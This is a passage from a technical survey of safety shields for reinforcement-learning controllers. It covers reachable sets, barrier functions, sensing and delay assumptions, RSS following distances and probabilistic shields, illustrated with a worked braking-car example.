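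Finer cells reduce this loss but increase the number of states. With 100 cells per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 states and a drone's six give a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. The designer can reduce the number of states by dropping every variable that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

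### Reachable sets with a safe terminal set

A shield can also check each action when the agent proposes it, without storing C. It computes every state the system could reach under any disturbance in W if it took the action for one period and then followed a fixed plan. The shield admits the action if all these states are safe and those at the final step lie in a safe terminal set, a simple invariant set in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely.

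For the car, the plan is full braking, and the terminal set is the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. Checking one period of acceleration followed by 34 periods of braking gives the same 36.0 m as before. An endless run needs the terminal set. Without it, a check that looked only one second ahead would approve the acceleration at 20 m from the obstacle, because the car covers about 18 m in that second, even though it could then no longer stop before the obstacle. If the run ends at the horizon of the check, the terminal set is unnecessary.

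The same induction applies. If the shield cannot verify a new action at the next step, the controller continues with the last verified plan, which leads to the terminal set under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. Falling back on this plan reduces performance but keeps the system safe.

Exact reachable sets are out of reach for most nonlinear systems. Verification software therefore computes an over-approximation, a larger set of a convenient shape that contains every reachable state. Its errors go in one direction only, because the shield may reject a safe action but will never admit an unsafe one. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues described the invariant set by linear inequalities Cx ≤ q (here C is a matrix) and the reachable set as a zonotope, a box stretched and sheared by a matrix G around a centre c. An action passes if

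Cc + |CG|·1 ≤ q,

where 1 is a vector of ones. In each row, the first term is the value at the centre and the second is the most that the spread around it can add.

This method can handle general nonlinear dynamics, with uncertainty in the initial state, the dynamics and the disturbances, as long as each uncertainty lies in a bounded, closed set. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation it requires grows polynomially with the number of state variables for most set shapes. They contrast it with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which solves the safety game on continuous states. That method can represent sets of any shape but becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables.

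The designer still has to supply a terminal set. A stopped car is safe if the obstacle is stationary, but not if the obstacle is another vehicle that may hit it. The terminal set then depends on time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include it in an optimisation-based check without losing the guarantee.

A model that computes the state only every 0.1 s leaves out what happens between decisions. This is not a problem for the car because d never increases. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues assumed that each disturbance stays constant for a whole period.

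### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h describes the safe set by a formula. It is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Instead of computing future states, the shield limits how fast h may fall. The method applies to systems in which the action enters linearly,

ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u + w,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state of the safe set some available action u satisfies

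∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + g(x)u + w) ≥ −κ(h(x)) for every w in W.

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the state is far from the edge of the safe set but not at all on the edge, so the state cannot cross it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) gives the condition without disturbances and with the opposite sign, so that the safe set is h ≤ 0.

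Because the inequality is linear in u, a shield can compute the permitted action closest to the agent's choice by solving a quadratic program, a standard and fast optimisation problem. This is a large part of the method's appeal.

For the car, the obvious candidate h = d does not work. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so no command can affect it immediately. The function has to include the stopping distance:

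h = d − v²/(2b), which changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b).

With κ(h) = ch for a constant c, the inequality becomes a ≤ b(ch/v − 1). At 20 m/s, the shield allows an acceleration of 2 m/s² only at distances of at least 60 m if c = 1 per second, but at distances down to 36.0 m if c = 10 per second.

This resembles the earlier result but is slightly too permissive. At 36 m the inequality allows 2 m/s², yet a car that holds this acceleration for 0.1 s ends up 1.3 cm outside the safe set. This happens because the inequality must hold at every instant, and the car's computer enforces it only ten times a second. A digital controller therefore needs an extra margin or a condition that covers the whole period between updates.

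The main difficulty is finding h. Krasowski and colleagues say this is far from trivial, especially with moving obstacles, and that computing such a function can take time exponential in the number of state variables. Kushwaha and Biron add that formulating one requires complete knowledge of the system, which is why many researchers combine barrier functions with approximate or learned models. A hard guarantee based on a learned model also requires a bound on the model's error.

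### How the shield changes an action, and what a benchmark found

All three methods let the shield identify safe actions, but the designer must still decide what the shield does when the policy chooses an unsafe one. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34.5 m from the obstacle, and the policy chooses to accelerate. By the formula above, the car must decelerate at about 2.5 m/s² or more.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three designs. Action replacement substitutes some safe action, which could be full braking or a random value between −6 and −2.5 m/s². Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy requested, so here it would apply −2.5 m/s². Action masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

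They compared the designs on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They concentrated on the quadrotor, which has six state variables, two actions and a disturbance of up to 0.1 on each of its two accelerations. They computed one robust control invariant set per task and used it for all three designs, so that differences in the results would come from how the shield changed the action. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3 and SAC, which choose from a continuous range of actions; DQN, which chooses from a list; and continuous and discrete versions of PPO.

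No shielded agent violated the specification during or after training. The table shows results on the quadrotor task, averaged over 30 runs after training. Replacement here means a random safe action, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Violation rate without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
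| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

In the three cases where the unshielded agent nearly always failed, adding a shield also greatly improved the reward. The discrete version of PPO had no violations after training even without a shield, although its safety was then not guaranteed. Adding a shield to this agent reduced the reward, slightly in some cases and clearly in others.

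Replacement, the crudest design, earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms. Small numerical errors can leave projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so projection still needs a fallback. It also places the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Masking gave mixed results, with a reward of −0.16 for TD3 but −0.43 for continuous PPO. Its version for continuous actions requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. The car could not use it in the situation above, because the centre of its full range, −2 m/s², is unsafe.

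Penalizing the agent for every intervention usually helped. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the penalty cut the share of steps in which the shield intervened from 23% to 10% and raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. Training PPO on the replacement action instead of the action it chose made performance worse, with the shield intervening in 86% of steps. Replacement actions violate PPO's assumption that its training data come from its current policy.

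The advice to add a penalty does not always hold. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that the only agent to learn the best route was one trained without penalties, which also gave the shield three ranked actions to choose from. A penalty may teach an agent to avoid the edge of the safe set even when the best route runs along it.

The zero violations are weaker evidence than they look, because Krasowski and colleagues drew the test disturbances from the same set W that they had used to compute the invariant set. The tests therefore show that their software implements the theorem correctly, but could not reveal an incorrect bound on the disturbances. They also drew the disturbances uniformly and independently, which almost never produces the rare sequences that a hard guarantee is meant to cover. The chance that both components fall in the worst tenth of their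 range for ten steps in a row is 1 in 10²⁰, so only the proof covers such a sequence.

Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real machines, because engineers often describe these with a simple model plus a disturbance term. That depends on whether the disturbance term covers the difference between the model and the machine, which their benchmark does not establish. They also acknowledge that the literature contains few real-world applications and little work on high-dimensional nonlinear systems. Their method of testing actions requires too much computation for larger systems, because it has to convert the invariant set into a list of inequalities.

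### Do worst-case sets forbid too much?

A common objection is that planning for the worst case makes a system too cautious to be useful, and an example from Könighofer and colleagues supports it. In one of their grid worlds, wind pushes a drone off course with 5% probability. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the drone flew all the way around a building and earned a lower final reward than with shields that tolerated a small risk and let it fly between the buildings.

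But assuming the worst case does not always hurt performance. In their other experiment, where a second drone tries to ram the first, the shield also assumed the worst case. The shielded agent never collided, reached a similar reward to the unshielded one and needed only a fraction of the training time. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise report that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments. However, these were small simulated tasks in which an accurate abstraction was easy to write.

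When a shield blocks too many actions, the model is usually the reason. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks as little as possible given its abstraction. For every action it blocks, there is an MDP consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far in which that action could lead to a violation, whatever the agent did later. To allow more actions, the designer has to know more about the system, compute more precisely or weaken the specification.

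Some of the lost performance comes from a poor choice of replacement action, and the designer can recover it without changing the safe set. Jin and colleagues point out that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck before it reaches its goal. Their shield checks several steps ahead and, if the agent's current plan would become unsafe, simulates alternatives with shielding active and picks the most promising one. In their grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best route. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of these simulations, because the shield still verifies every action before the robot executes it.

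More precise computation also allows somewhat less conservative behavior. For the car, replacing speed cells of 0.5 m/s with the exact formula reduces the computed stopping distance from about 40 m to 33 m without any new assumption. This takes only more computing time or mathematical effort, but larger systems may require too much of either. The disturbance bound can also depend on the state and the action, so that a drone plans for strong turbulence only where it can occur. Krasowski and colleagues mention work that learns such bounds from data, in which case the guarantee depends on the data.

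The remaining option is to shrink W itself, but doing so can lose the guarantee. Each disturbance that W includes increases the required distance. If the road may slope downhill and add up to 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration, the car can count on only 5.5 m/s² of braking, and the distance it needs at 20 m/s before it may accelerate rises from 36.0 to 39.3 m. If the designer wants to cover wet roads on which full braking achieves only 3 m/s², the distance rises to 70 m. In dry weather, a car with that shield would brake far earlier than it needs to.

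If the designer instead assumes that the brakes always deliver at least 8 m/s², the required distance falls to 27.5 m, and the car saves about 0.4 s on each stop from 20 m/s. But if the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², a car that brakes as late as this shield allows hits the obstacle at 10.1 m/s (36 km/h).

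## Assumptions about sensing, timing and other agents

The shield that lets the car accelerate at 36.0 m reads d and v without error, acts on them instantly and faces an obstacle that never moves. No real car meets any of these conditions. The designer has to replace each one with a weaker condition that a real car can meet, and each replacement increases the distance the car must keep from the obstacle.

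An assume-guarantee contract records this exchange. It is a pair (A, G), in which A describes how everything outside the controller may behave and G is the specification. A controller satisfies the contract if

G holds in every run in which A holds.

If assumption A fails, the contract places no requirements on the controller. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) uses this form of contract for a set of driving rules with a proof of collision avoidance.

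### Assumptions that are too strong or too weak

A contract is vacuous if its assumption A is so strong that its guarantee G follows from A whatever the controller does. Suppose A is that the obstacle is never less than 50 m away. A controller that holds the accelerator down satisfies this contract, because A is false in every run in which the car reaches the obstacle. A simple test for vacuity is therefore to substitute a deliberately terrible controller and check whether the proof still holds.

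The test does not detect assumptions that are consistent but false. If A states that full braking slows the car by at least 100 m/s², the shield can let a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerate with only about 4 m to go. A controller that only accelerates still crashes in this model, so the contract passes the test. But no road tyre can brake nearly that hard, so no real stop satisfies A and the guarantee covers no real trip. Detecting such a false assumption requires measurements.

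The opposite fault is an A so weak that no controller can satisfy the contract, which makes the contract unrealizable. If A allows the brakes to fail completely, no controller can protect a car that is already moving. If A also allows the obstacle to drive at the car, even a parked car is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues note that it is impossible to compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements. They see the same dilemma with sensors and actuators. Leaving their failures out of the model is too optimistic, but assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

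Some contracts can be satisfied only by a useless controller. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that without a tight specification, standing still may be the only verifiable action for a car at an urban intersection.

### When the state is only partly known

Suppose the range sensor is off by at most 1 m. A reading of 37 m then means that the obstacle is between 36 and 38 m away. The assumption "the state is known" becomes "the state lies in a known set X(y)", where y is the reading, and the shield may admit an action u only if

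f(x, u, w) is in C for every x in X(y) and every w in W.

For the car, the shield only has to check the shortest distance in the set, so it requires a reading of 37.0 m instead of 36.0 m before it allows acceleration at 20 m/s. A speed error of 0.5 m/s raises the required reading by more, about 1.8 m, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

The car is an easy case because full braking keeps it in C from every state in C, so the shield can always brake without knowing exactly where the car is. In general, every state in X(y) may have a safe action while no single action is safe for all of them. For example, a fixed-wing drone in fog may be about to pass a building when its sensors don't show which side the building is on. Turning left is safe in one case and turning right in the other, and the drone can't stop to take more measurements. Because an invariant set of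 states is not enough in such cases, the designer needs a collection of sets in which each set has one action that leads to a set in the collection, whatever the sensors report next.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields of this kind for finite partially observable MDPs, in which an observation may fit several states. The shield keeps a list of every state consistent with the actions and observations so far. After each action, it replaces the listed states with their possible successors and removes those that could not have produced the new observation. Whether the agent can still be certain of avoiding the unsafe states depends only on which states are on the list, not on how likely each one is. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

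If the specification only requires the agent to avoid unsafe states, the model must include every transition that happens in reality, but it may also include transitions that never happen. (Carr and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round when they introduce the result, but their definition and theorem require it in this form.) If the agent must also reach a goal, extra transitions can be harmful, because the shield might rely on a route that doesn't exist.

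The theorems allow the model to differ from reality only in its transitions and rewards, so the part that links states to observations must be correct. Suppose a camera can report a clear road when there is an obstacle. If the model excludes this error, the shield can remove the true state from its set of possible states, and the proof no longer applies. If the model allows the error in every frame, the shield can never rule out an obstacle and the car may never drive. A usable assumption limits the error, for example to at most three frames in a row, which at ten frames per second adds a delay of up to 0.3 s.

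The lists also make the computation harder, since n states have 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists, or about 10³⁰ for 100 states. Könighofer and colleagues mention conservative shields, which allow only some of the safe actions, as a way around this. Giving the agent the list without a shield takes less computation. Carr and colleagues tried this too, and it helped learning somewhat, but the agents still made unsafe choices. The list summarizes the past, and the agent still has to work out which actions will end badly.

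### Measurement-robust barrier functions and learned perception

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat the same problem for continuous states. The controller has an estimate x̂ that differs from the true state by at most ε. Ideally, it would look for an action that satisfies the barrier condition in every state within that distance. Since this is hard to compute, Dean and colleagues check a stricter condition at the estimate alone:

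∇h(x̂)·(f₀(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −κ(h(x̂)).

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast ∇h·f₀, κ(h) and ∇h·g change with the state. The |u| term is needed because an action's effect may depend on the state, in which case the uncertainty in that effect grows with the size of the action. If the car's only error is in the range reading, these constants and the |u| term are unnecessary, and the ideal condition reduces to subtracting 1 m from the reading.

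Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate its position and tilt. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the robust version, which assumed errors of at most 0.2. However, the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. They also estimated the L constants from the slopes between points on a grid, which can miss steeper slopes between those points.

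The harder question is where ε comes from. A hard guarantee needs a bound on the error for every possible image. As Dean and colleagues point out, machine learning usually studies the average error, and a perception system with an average error of 10 cm may be wrong by 20 m on a few images. They use a simplified bound that depends on the training data near the state x:

error at x ≤ Lγ + σ/√n(x),

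where n(x) is the number of training examples within distance γ of x, and L and σ are constants of the learning method. If, say, Lγ is 0.5 m and σ is 5 m, an error bound of 1 m requires 100 examples near every state the car might visit. Where there are no examples, there is no bound at all. Dean and colleagues also relate this formula to a bound for one class of regression methods that holds only with high probability, and a safety proof built on such a bound is then no longer a hard guarantee.

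They also assume that each image determines the state uniquely. Fog and dirt on the lens violate this assumption, since many different scenes can then produce nearly the same grey image. A bound on the error in d also can't cover the worst perception errors. It can cover a reading of 41 m instead of 40 m, which is within some reasonable ε, but if the car fails to detect the obstacle, there is no value of d to which the bound could apply.

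Redundant sensors are the usual remedy. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye require at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can validate the sensing. This is plausible if the subsystems fail independently. If each of two subsystems fails in 3 out of 100,000 hours, both then fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if even 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as fog that blinds both, the joint rate is about 300 times higher. The safety argument therefore needs evidence of independence, which is much harder to test than either subsystem alone.

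### Motion between samples

A discrete-time proof covers only the moments when the controller samples the state. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 2 m between samples taken every 0.1 s, so a discrete-time model can place it on one side of a power line at one sample and on the other side at the next without registering a collision.

Sampling also leaves a gap in barrier functions, which put the car 1.3 cm outside the safe set in the earlier example. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin that makes up for this. With h positive in the safe set, their least conservative margin with a simple formula gives the condition

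rate of change of h at the sample ≥ −γh/T + Tη/2,

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 and η limits how quickly that rate can worsen during one period T. For the car, η is 2.67 m/s². With γ = 1, the condition again allows 2 m/s² at 20 m/s only from 36.0 m, and the extra term corresponds to a distance of T²η/2, which is exactly the missing 1.3 cm.

The match is exact because h is a quadratic function of time when the car's acceleration is constant. For more complicated systems, the margin is larger than necessary, and too large a margin can ruin the controller. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation. In some cases, an older, larger margin prevented the system from completing its task, while their margin did not.

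*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares the value of h at the start and end of each sampling period and adds a buffer for what happens in between. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves only that the system stays within a slightly larger set than the intended one. A designer who uses that theorem for the car should move the edge of the intended set away from the obstacle by as much as the larger set extends past it.

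### Delays, missed deadlines and saturated brakes

Delay costs the car far more than sampling. Suppose that 0.2 s pass between a measurement and the moment at which the resulting command reaches the brakes. In the worst case, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during this time because of earlier commands, and then for the control period of 0.1 s as well. Putting 0.3 s into the earlier formula in place of 0.1 s gives

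20 · 0.3 + ½ · 2 · 0.3² + (20 + 2 · 0.3)²/(2 · 6) ≈ 41.5 m.

With the 1 m range error, the shield needs a reading of 42.5 m instead of 36.0 m. Most of the difference is the 4 m the car covers in 0.2 s. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a delayed system can violate its constraints even when its nominal performance is acceptable, so good average behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it will satisfy them.

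The shield can require less distance if it stores the commands sent during the delay. If the car was coasting during that time, a reading of 41.0 m is enough. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) includes this memory in the safety game. With a delay of k steps, the shield has an old state and the last k actions, and it accounts for every state the system could now be in. Because the game can grow exponentially with k, the algorithm starts with no delay and adds one step at a time. After each addition, it deletes the states from which the agent can no longer win, since a longer delay cannot make them winnable again.

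Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested these shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with a deliberately reckless driving agent and time steps of 0.5 s. With longer delays, the car braked earlier as it approached an intersection, and the shield switched on and off several times because it kept preparing for worst cases that did not occur. In a second scenario with pedestrians, computing the shield took 0.8 s without delay and 119 s with a delay of three steps. The car did not violate its specification in either scenario, but in the pedestrian scenario it occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action. This cannot happen if the model includes all of the simulator's possible behavior, and they attribute it to discretization errors. They had already made the model pessimistic by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking, so a gap between model and system can remain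 despite such precautions, even when the system is a simulator.

Assuming a fixed maximum delay means assuming that the computer always finishes on time. The weakly hard model instead allows at most m misses in any K consecutive deadlines. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle's throttle control that can tolerate three misses in 20. *SAW* (2020) stresses that hard guarantees are still possible because the number of misses is bounded. But the proof must also include what the actuator does after a miss, and *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends the model to cover this.

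For the car, this choice matters more than the range error. Take three misses in 20, leave out the delay and the range error, and suppose the shield has just allowed the car to accelerate at 20 m/s:

- If the actuator holds its last command, three misses in a row prolong the acceleration to 0.4 s, and the car needs 44.2 m.
- If the actuator releases both pedals, the car needs 45.1 m. That may seem odd, since coasting is milder than accelerating, but later misses now interrupt the braking too.
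- If the actuator brakes fully, the car needs only 36.0 m. It will then also brake hard every time the computer is late, which the driver behind may not expect.

Actuators also have limits. Breeden and colleagues restrict the control input to a bounded set, whereas the theorem of Dean and colleagues lets it be as large as necessary. A controller proved safe without a bound might command 9 m/s² of braking on a real car and get only 6. The car's barrier function avoids this problem because its stopping distance is based on braking at 6 m/s², but it treats full braking as immediate. If the brakes take 0.3 s to reach full force, the car travels about 3 m further. Software can also hide a violated limit. According to Dean and colleagues, engineers often let the optimisation violate the safety constraint with a large penalty so that it always has a solution, and the relaxed controller does not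 necessarily enforce safety.

### Models of other drivers

If a car driving ahead at 20 m/s takes the place of the stationary obstacle, the distance the learner needs depends on what the other driver might do, which designers cannot look up in a data sheet. Krasowski says models of other road users are generally harder to obtain than a model of the vehicle itself.

An adversarial model lets the other driver do anything physically possible. A bounded-behaviour model sets a limit, such as a maximum deceleration, and allows everything within it. A probabilistic model states how often each behaviour occurs. RSS, the rule set that Hasuo formalizes, comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and uses bounded behaviour. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most a_acc during this time and then brakes by at least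 b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The minimum safe distance is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρa_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}.

The first three terms are the earlier formula with ρ in place of T, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the gap is at least d_min, the rear car may drive freely within its limits. If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It must brake by at least b_min after the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction, similar to the one for an invariant set.

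With the car's values (ρ = 0.3 s, a_acc = 2 m/s² and b_min = 6 m/s²), the first three terms again give 41.5 m. The table shows the gap for different models of the front car when both cars drive at 20 m/s and the sensors are exact. The probabilities are made up.

| Model of the front car | Gap needed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: it may stop dead | 41.5 m | Everything except reversing |
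| Bounded: it brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 21.5 m | Every run in which it keeps to the limit |
| Bounded: it brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 16.5 m | Every run in which it keeps to the limit |
| Probabilistic: it exceeds 8 m/s² in 1% of emergency stops | 16.5 m | At least 99% of its emergency stops |

If the designer assumes the front car brakes at 8 m/s² but it brakes at 10, it stops in 5 m less than expected. The rear car may then hit it at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), even though the rear car responded exactly as RSS requires.

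The formula's proof relies on the unstated assumption that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. If the designer sets b_max to 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero, but the cars still need a gap of about 1.1 m because they come closest while both are moving.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the adversarial model because it treats every car ahead as stationary, which they say prevents a normal flow of traffic. This seems overstated at 20 m/s, where the required gap is 41.5 m, roughly the two seconds that many driving instructors teach. At 35 m/s the gap grows to 116 m, or 3.3 seconds, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep filling it. The model fails altogether when several cars are nearby, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that avoiding such situations would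 mean not driving at all.

Probabilistic models avoid both the excessive gaps and the arbitrary limit, but they depend on how the learner itself behaves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this argument about simulators. A simulator may correctly predict the accident rate of one driving policy, but a new policy might, once in a hundred million times, do something strange that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulator does not include this reaction, its prediction for the new policy can be wrong. Estimates of how often other drivers brake hard have the same problem, because those drivers respond to the car behind them. The problem is especially serious for RL, since training keeps changing the policy. A bounded model does not need updating when the policy changes, as long as the other drivers stay within the bound.

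A bound can still be wrong from the start. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assumed in their CARLA experiment that a pedestrian moves at most 1 m per step, or 2 m/s, which covers a brisk walk but not a child running after a ball.

### Legal and passive safety

No car can rule out every collision, so designers often weaken the specification. Krasowski and colleagues report that they often reduce it to legal or passive safety, under which an unavoidable violation caused by another agent does not count as unsafe. Legal safety requires the car to follow traffic rules. Passive safety, in the sense common in robotics, requires the robot to be at rest whenever a collision happens. If a parked van rolls into a car that has already stopped, the car meets both requirements.

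The best argument for such specifications is that the alternatives are unrealizable. Such specifications also divide duties among drivers in a way that people can check, because each driver's duties depend on observable quantities such as speed and distance. In the RSS model, no collisions happen if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, so every collision can be traced to someone who broke a rule.

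However, a collision can injure people regardless of who is at fault. Legal safety also excludes some ordinary behaviour, such as tailgating or stepping into the road while looking at a phone. A car that never causes an accident could still be in many more accidents than a human driver who anticipates such behaviour. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Passive safety alone has no such rule, so it allows a robot car to stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

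Fault also depends on the parameters. A car that follows at 16.5 m and hits a front car braking at 10 m/s² is blameless if the regulator has set b_max to 8 m/s², but at fault if b_max is 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values to regulation.

If the training penalty covers only collisions that are the car's own fault, the policy may learn behavior that makes other collisions more likely, such as braking sharply in front of a tailgater to save time. Legal safety is therefore reasonable to prove as a hard guarantee, but it is a poor training objective. Designers still need to penalize the excluded collisions during training and estimate how often they happen.

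### Operational design domains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. It expresses the numerical limits in A as conditions of use. For example, the assumption that full braking achieves at least 6 m/s² becomes a restriction to dry asphalt, gentle slopes and tyres with enough tread, and the assumption that the range error is at most 1 m becomes a ban on driving in fog. A limit on pedestrian speed may become a restriction to fenced motorways, where there should be no pedestrians.

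The designer can also define several domains with different parameters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest separate values for wet roads, ice and snow. Suppose that on a wet road the rear car can count on braking at only 3 m/s², while the front car, with better tyres, may brake at up to 5 m/s². The required gap at 20 m/s is then 36.8 m, compared with 21.5 m on a dry road where the front car may brake at up to 10 m/s².

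Not every assumption can be turned into a condition of use this easily. An operator can avoid driving in the rain, but no condition of use stops the driver ahead from braking harder than expected. Even when there is a suitable condition, relying on it assumes that meeting it makes the original assumption true. "No rain" is easy to check but does not ensure that the car can brake at 6 m/s², since a dry road may have leaves or oil on it. A domain can also be so narrow that the contract becomes nearly vacuous again. A guarantee that holds only on an empty, dry, straight road in daylight may be true but of little interest to buyers.

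Conditions can also change during a trip. If fog suddenly blinds the sensors 42.5 m from a stationary obstacle, the car can still brake fully and stop in time. If instead the road turns wet at that point and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 m to stop, so no command can prevent a collision. The car therefore has to slow down before it reaches the wet stretch, which requires a forecast or a friction estimate as well as a rule about where it may drive.

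## Probabilistic guarantees in models with finitely many states

A probabilistic guarantee can allow a drone to fly where a rare gust could push it into a wall, but only if the designer knows how likely such gusts are. For an MDP with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the relevant risks exactly. In practice the probabilities usually come from data, and the guarantee then also depends on how much data the designer collected and how.

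### The smallest risk still achievable

Let mₕ(s) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. If s is itself unsafe, mₕ(s) is 1. From a safe state, m₀(s) is 0, and for larger h

mₕ(s) = minₐ mₕ(s, a), where mₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · mₕ₋₁(s′),

with the sum running over all next states s′. The quantity mₕ(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and the safest actions afterwards. The computer fills in a table for h = 0, uses it to fill in the table for h = 1, and so on.

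A probabilistic shield with threshold θ allows action a in state s if mₕ(s, a) ≤ θ. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses such a shield with h = 100 and θ = 5%. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. This fallback ensures that the agent always has an allowed action, but the 5% limit does not apply when it is used.

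The lookahead h must be long enough to reach the danger. In one test environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road and failed in 40.1% of runs. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the failure rate was zero.

### A limit on each choice does not limit the run

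Suppose a car's route has four obstacles. At each one, the policy can brake early, which always stops the car before the obstacle, or brake late, which saves a little time but causes a collision in 10% of cases because the road may be slippery. A collision ends the trip. The specification permits a collision on at most 10% of trips.

Because the car can brake early at all later obstacles, late braking has a risk of 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 10% wherever it happens. A shield with θ = 10% therefore allows it every time, and a policy that always brakes late has a collision with probability

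1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The numbers follow a four-step example by Könighofer and colleagues. The calculation assumes that the car will take the safest actions later, but the shield never enforces this. At the next obstacle, the shield starts a new calculation that leaves out the risk the car has already run. Brorholt and colleagues accept this to keep the computation tractable.

The obvious fix is for the shield to add up the risk as the car drives. Braking late at the first obstacle already reaches the 10% limit. Braking late again at the second would add 0.9 · 10% = 9%, so the shield blocks it, and the car brakes early for the rest of the trip. This method works as long as the car can only collide or continue along the same road. It fails when random events can lead the car onto different roads.

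### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Suppose a road closure sends the car through a tunnel or over a bridge, each with probability 50%, and each road has one obstacle. Late braking again hits the obstacle in 10% of cases, but the limit is now a collision on 5% of trips. A policy that brakes late only in the tunnel meets the limit exactly, and so does one that brakes late only on the bridge. A policy that brakes late on both roads collides on 10% of trips.

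Suppose the car is in the tunnel and the policy selects late braking. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done on the bridge, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that brakes late only in the tunnel. If it allows the action, it must block late braking on the bridge, which interferes with the safe policy that brakes late only there.

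Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use an argument of this form in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* to prove that no shield can both enforce a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their example has two equally likely branches, actions that are certain to fail, and a limit of 50%. They extend the example to every limit strictly between 0 and 1, using an MDP with five states and no loops. Their theorem covers shields with access to the full history, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its earlier actions.

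A probability limit applies to the average over all possible runs, but a shield observes only one of them. This is not a problem when the limit is zero, because any action that carries risk then breaks the specification, whatever the policy would do in other runs. The shield can therefore check each run separately. This is why shields that provide hard guarantees can avoid blocking more actions than necessary, given their model.

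### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

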